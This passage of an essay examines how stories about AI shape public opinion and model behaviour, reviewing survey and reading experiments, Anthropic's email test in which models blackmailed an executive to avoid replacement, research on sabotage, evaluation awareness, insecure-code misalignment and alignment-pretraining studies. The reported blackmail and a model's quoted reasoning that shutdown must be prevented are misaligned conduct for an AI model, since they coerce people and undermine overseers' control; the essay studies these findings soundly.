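| Risk felt closer, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
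| Risk felt closer, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| More support for action, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| More support for action, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer by about the same amount, but they changed people's views on satellite policy much more than their views on science funding. A vivid story can therefore make a danger feel real without changing what people think governments should do about it.

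The effect also depended on prior knowledge. Among people who said they knew little about science funding, the personal story raised support for that funding by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, and among the rest it had almost no effect. The satellite experiment showed a similar but weaker pattern. If the same is true of AI, stories should have the most influence on people who know little about it, and that group has presumably been shrinking. But using a chatbot every day teaches people very little about a machine far more intelligent than they are, so on that subject most of them may be as easily swayed by a good story as they were in 2019.

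*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested whether nonfiction that describes software in human terms changes people's views of AI. Participants gave their views before and after reading a packet of news and background material. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment in which regular and occasional users of AI read or watch the same piece of science fiction. Without one, it is impossible to say how much fiction still influences people who use AI daily.

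### Novels and gatekeeper machines

None of these studies tests a singularity novel, and no experiment on a story about a gatekeeper AI appears to have been published. Almost all the evidence on fiction and AI comes from films and television. Applying it to *Accelerando* or *Singularity Sky* would be a mistake because their audiences and messages are so different.

If a novel has 200,000 readers in a country with 250 million adults, fewer than one adult in a thousand has read it, and a typical opinion poll would probably include one reader at most. Even if the novel completely changed every reader's mind, no poll would show it. Novels may also reach the public indirectly, through films that borrow from them or through researchers and executives who read them, but an ordinary survey cannot trace an idea back to the novel it came from.

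In a typical killer-robot film, the machine hates or ignores people, who defeat it or at least escape. The humanoids in "With Folded Hands" are machines devoted to people, and the Machines in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" may well be right to control the economy. A survey question about whether computers will become more powerful than people doesn't distinguish between readers who fear Skynet, readers who fear the humanoids, and readers who would like Asimov's Machines to take over the economy.

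Some of Cave and colleagues' results suggest that people understand the fear behind Williamson's story without having read it. They had meant their description of "the perfect friend", always ready to listen and meet every desire, to be wholly positive, and were surprised that nearly three times as many people were concerned by it as excited. Cave and Dihal had argued that each hope about AI comes with its own fear, since a machine that spares people their chores may also leave them with nothing to do. Underhill learns this when the humanoids take over his business.

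An experiment on gatekeeper stories would be easy to run because several of the stories are short. Researchers could give one group "With Folded Hands", another a story in which a machine attacks people, and a third a story of similar length without machines. They could then ask the readers how likely people are to lose control of AI, and whether they would accept a machine that prevented dangerous inventions. The second question matters because Williamson's story could leave a reader more worried about AI but more opposed to the kind of AI nanny that Goertzel proposed as a remedy.

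In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose randomly assigning people to different simulated futures and measuring how they behave. For example, a volunteer could spend an hour under an AI guardian that refuses certain requests, instead of reading about one. Rahwan and colleagues admit that there are serious threats to the validity of such experiments, and think this is why few scientists have tried them. Volunteers who know the simulation will end in an hour may tolerate a guardian they would hate to live under.

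### Whether dramatic stories mislead people or prepare them

*Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a report by the Royal Society and a Cambridge research centre, sets out the limitations of the usual stories about AI. Cave, who worked on the project, and his colleagues give examples of the harm these stories could do. Exaggerated hopes may lead people to trust untrustworthy systems, and exaggerated fears may keep useful medical tools out of hospitals. People who imagine AI as an armed robot may also overlook a biased program that rejects their loan application.

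Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, worry more about people overestimating what AI can do. Other researchers had drawn attention by finding a rough map of the world inside a language model. Altmeyer and colleagues recovered a rough map from a small, untrained neural network after feeding it data that included blurred coordinates. They argue that people tend to see human qualities in such patterns, and that science-fiction images of threatening robots make people more likely to believe inflated claims.

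Other writers think the stories help. The Conversation's *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* draws this lesson from the Terminator's killer robots. The general argument is that people can't experience a catastrophe before deciding whether to prevent it, so they have to imagine it. Ashkinaze and colleagues' results give this some support, since their stories made distant risks feel closer, but those stories were far more realistic than a Terminator film.

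In 2023, President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI threatens the world, before signing an executive order on AI that October. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about. The film could be seen as misleading Biden or as preparing him. It may also have made no difference, since Reed's remark leaves open whether Biden was already worried, and officials had been working on the order for months.

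A critic can't show that a story misled people without knowing what they should have believed. This is easy to judge for some beliefs. Most AI systems have no body, so people who think that AI means robots are wrong, and films are a plausible cause. It is much harder to judge the belief that machines will become more powerful than people. In Cave and colleagues' survey, 30% of people thought this likely, but experts disagreed about it then and still do. If a film raised somebody's estimate of the probability from 10% to 30%, nobody could say with confidence whether the new estimate was more accurate.

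Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared the views of 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts on 71 possible developments. The experts generally thought the developments more likely, and they saw less risk and more benefit. If films had generally inflated public expectations, one might predict that the public would give dramatic developments higher probabilities than the experts did. The comparison covers many mundane developments and a few that resemble thriller plots, so it does not rule out exaggerated fears about particular ones. But the public's main disagreement with the experts seems to be about whether AI will be good for people, which training in computer science doesn't settle.

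The stories might also mislead people about how much they can influence AI. In Cave and colleagues' survey, 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and many of them said companies, governments or scientists would go ahead whatever the public thought. Cave and colleagues suggested testing whether stories that let an audience imagine taking part in AI's development would make people feel less helpless. Gatekeeper stories would make a useful comparison, because in most of them the machine makes the important decisions before any ordinary person hears about it.

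## AI systems trained on stories about AI

Companies train language models on text that includes novels, plot summaries and arguments about whether machines will turn against people. Fiction may therefore affect how AI systems behave, as well as what people expect of them.

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Suppose its training text includes 1,000 scenes in which a computer discovers that somebody plans to switch it off, and in 700 of them it fights back. Given the opening of a similar scene, the model should continue it with a fight about 70% of the time. Real models blend many kinds of text instead of counting scenes, but they also tend to continue a passage the way similar passages continued. This is harmless when somebody has asked for a story, but it could do damage when the model is managing a company's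 email and its instructions happen to read like the start of a thriller.

Nonfiction could have a similar effect. A model trained on enough articles claiming that AIs resist shutdown may resist shutdown itself when its instructions call it an AI.

Developers try to correct such habits in post-training, a later stage in which they show the model examples of good answers and reward it for giving similar ones. Researchers disagree about how much of what a model learns in pretraining remains afterward.

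### A test that reads like a thriller

In 2025 Anthropic published a test in which a model handled email for an invented company. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and that he was having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to expose the affair, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials. Anthropic had deliberately left the models no ethical way to reach their goals, and at the time it knew of no such threats outside tests.

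In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic considered three possible causes of the blackmail. Their training for good behaviour might have accidentally encouraged it, their training for other skills might have done so, or their safety training might have had gaps in which the model fell back on habits from pretraining. They concluded that the gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, while in the test the model acts by itself, using software tools.

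They think Claude treated the test as the beginning of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. They add that it "most likely" learned this from science fiction, but none of their experiments tested that hypothesis by removing science fiction from a model's pretraining.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name, although it misbehaved fairly often as Claude too. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour partly to the name Claude. This helps explain why the training failed, but not where the bad behaviour came from.

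### What reduced the misbehaviour

Kutasov and colleagues then tried several kinds of extra training. In the table, "three tests" means the average rate of misbehaviour in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Measured on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | Three tests | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | Three tests | 22% | 3% |
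| Examples of an AI advising people who face ethical dilemmas | Three tests | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about Claude's principles, with many stories of good AIs | Blackmail only | 65% | 19% |

The advice was the most efficient training material, since 3 million tokens of it matched the effect of 85 million tokens of temptation scenes (a token averages about three-quarters of a word). It was also the less obvious choice, because in these examples a person faces the dilemma and the AI only comments. Training on scenes that closely resemble a test can teach a model to pass the test and little else. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenes, and it almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Opus 4.5.

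Stories also helped without the other documents. Kutasov and colleagues had a model write fiction about superintelligent AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. They trained another model on 14 million tokens of these stories, about as much text as a hundred novels. It misbehaved significantly less in the tests, though the stories weren't written to address blackmail.

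In a later experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories to their documents about the constitution, and misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, so a rate of 30% would drop to between 23% and 10%. Many of these stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and the narrator described how the AI made its decisions and stayed calm. The researchers are not sure these details mattered. Any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked just as well.

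Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. A footnote adds that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was well under 1% but not zero, and that newer models' pretraining data may have included information about the test. A model that recognizes the test may pass it without being safer elsewhere. The experiments in the table avoid this problem because Anthropic had pretrained the models before it published the test. But those experiments cover only a few invented situations, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out others in which Claude would do serious harm.

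### Where else the behaviour could have come from

The case against blaming the rewards in post-training is incomplete. Kutasov and colleagues point out that models behaved better as reward training went on. But they ran that experiment on tasks chosen to teach harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about whether rewards for coding or other skills had taught Claude to pursue a goal at any cost.

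Even if the behavior comes from pretraining, the pretraining data contains much more than science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes Anthropic as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Such text would include news reports and safety researchers' own warnings. Stories about people may matter too. The threatened employee who discovers the boss's affair is familiar from crime fiction, and a model could continue that plot even if its training data contained no stories about AI.

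The model might also have worked out the plan for itself. In a transcript that Kutasov and colleagues reprint, a model reasons that shutdown would stop it from serving its goal, so it must prevent the shutdown. Susan Calvin says much the same about the Machines in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", which protect themselves for humanity's sake. Claude could have picked up this reasoning from Asimov, but Omohundro expected AIs with almost any goal to reason this way, and the test supplied both the goal and the threat of shutdown.

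Training on material that contains no stories can also lead to bad behaviour. Quanta Magazine (2025) described how Jan Betley and his colleagues trained existing models to write computer code with security holes. One of the models then generated statements that AIs should rule the world and enslave humans. These sound like a film villain's lines, so the model may have drawn them from fiction in its earlier training data, even though it was the training on insecure code that triggered them.

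Another reason to doubt the improvement is that, in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested (Fortune, 2025). Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research also saw this when they evaluated the model. Anthropic said this did not undermine its judgement that the model was safe, but took it as an urgent sign that its tests should be more realistic.

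Finally, the fact that a remedy works doesn't show what caused the problem. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. Similarly, stories about good AIs could reduce blackmail regardless of what caused it.

### Pretraining with good and bad AIs

A better way to find the cause is to pretrain several models from scratch and change only what they read about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. These are tiny by commercial standards. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens, in one of four versions:

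- ordinary text, mostly from the web;
- the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000;
- ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents in which AIs misbehave;
- ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents in which AIs face similar choices and behave well.

The invented documents included research papers, news articles, science-fiction passages and film plots. Tice and colleagues then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with one good and one bad option. Only some of the scenarios matched the invented documents. The table shows how often each model picked the bad option. The last column gives the rate on the matched scenarios after post-training, when the instructions also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

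| What the model read about AI | Matched scenarios | Other scenarios | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |

A model guessing between the two options would pick the bad one half the time. The rates of 45% and 51% are close to that, so they may partly reflect confusion rather than bad intentions. The effect of the good documents is much too large for confusion to explain, and it also appeared in scenarios that none of the documents covered.

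The third row is surprising because the model that had read most about bad AIs behaved better after post-training than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train bad behaviour out of a model that has a clear idea of it. Timing mattered, however. When they added the documents about bad AIs only in the last 1% of training, the model picked the bad option 74% of the time, and still 43% of the time after post-training.

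Tice and colleagues also tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast artificial companion. These helped far less than the short documents about high-stakes choices. Most of a novel is scenery, plot and other characters, and a small model may not generalize from a story about a kind companion to being honest about its own shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues got better results from stories, but they used larger models and wrote the stories around a particular set of principles.

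OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, is less encouraging. Its researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of the company's o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents, another on as many bad ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents had mostly similar effects, and when the models worked by themselves on longer tasks, all three had about the same average score.

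Blackmail was a partial exception. The copy trained on good AIs did better than the one trained on bad AIs, but the copy trained on neither did worst. OpenAI suggests that documents about AI misbehaviour may make the subject more prominent for a model, whether or not the AI in them misbehaves. If so, even a story about a bad AI could help. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments the improvement lasted through later training aimed at harmlessness. Good examples may need later training that builds on them.

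### Whether authors should write fewer dark stories

Science fiction authors have some reason for concern. Removing text about AI from the training data made Tice and colleagues' models pick the bad option less often, and bad documents added late in training did lasting harm. Authors can't know at which stage of training a company will use their books.

A single author can change very little of what AI models are trained on. A novel of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, or one part in four million of the training data for Tice and colleagues' small models. The documents about bad AIs that the researchers added contained as much text as 40,000 novels. A famous story has more influence because reviews, summaries and jokes repeat it, but its author can't withdraw it once it has spread. Dark stories may also help human readers by making a distant danger feel closer.

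Developers have far more control because they choose what goes into pretraining, and Tice and colleagues' results suggest that adding good examples works better than removing bad ones. Kutasov and colleagues did not ask novelists to change anything, and the main failure they identified was in Anthropic's own safety training. Press coverage shifted the emphasis to the stories. The headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) omits the words "most likely" and does not mention the gaps in safety training. Such articles may themselves end up in pretraining data, adding more accounts of an AI that blackmails people.

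Many authors also never agreed to have their work used. IFLScience reported Anthropic's explanation and noted that the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over the use of their books. In Poets & Writers' *A Clanker of a Creator*, a novelist whose first book is on the settlement's list wrote that its plot, characters and figures of speech had gone into Claude from a pirated copy. Reuters' *Author who coined ‘steampunk’ genre sues Anthropic* (2026) reports that K. W. Jeter, the science-fiction writer who coined the word "steampunk", also sued the company in June 2026, accusing it of downloading pirated books to train its models. Even if a novel can be part of the cause of what a model does, it would be unfair to take the novel without asking and then blame the novelist.

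It isn't always clear which stories are dark. Tice and colleagues' filter looked for negative descriptions of intelligent machines. It would probably catch Skynet, but could easily miss the Machines of "The Evitable Conflict", which Calvin admires although they secretly overrule people. A developer who wanted a model to accept human control would have more reason to worry about that story than about many with an obvious villain. The good documents that worked so well for Tice and colleagues often show an AI considering a harmful act before rejecting it, so even a story written to improve a model's behaviour may need some of the same material as a dark one.
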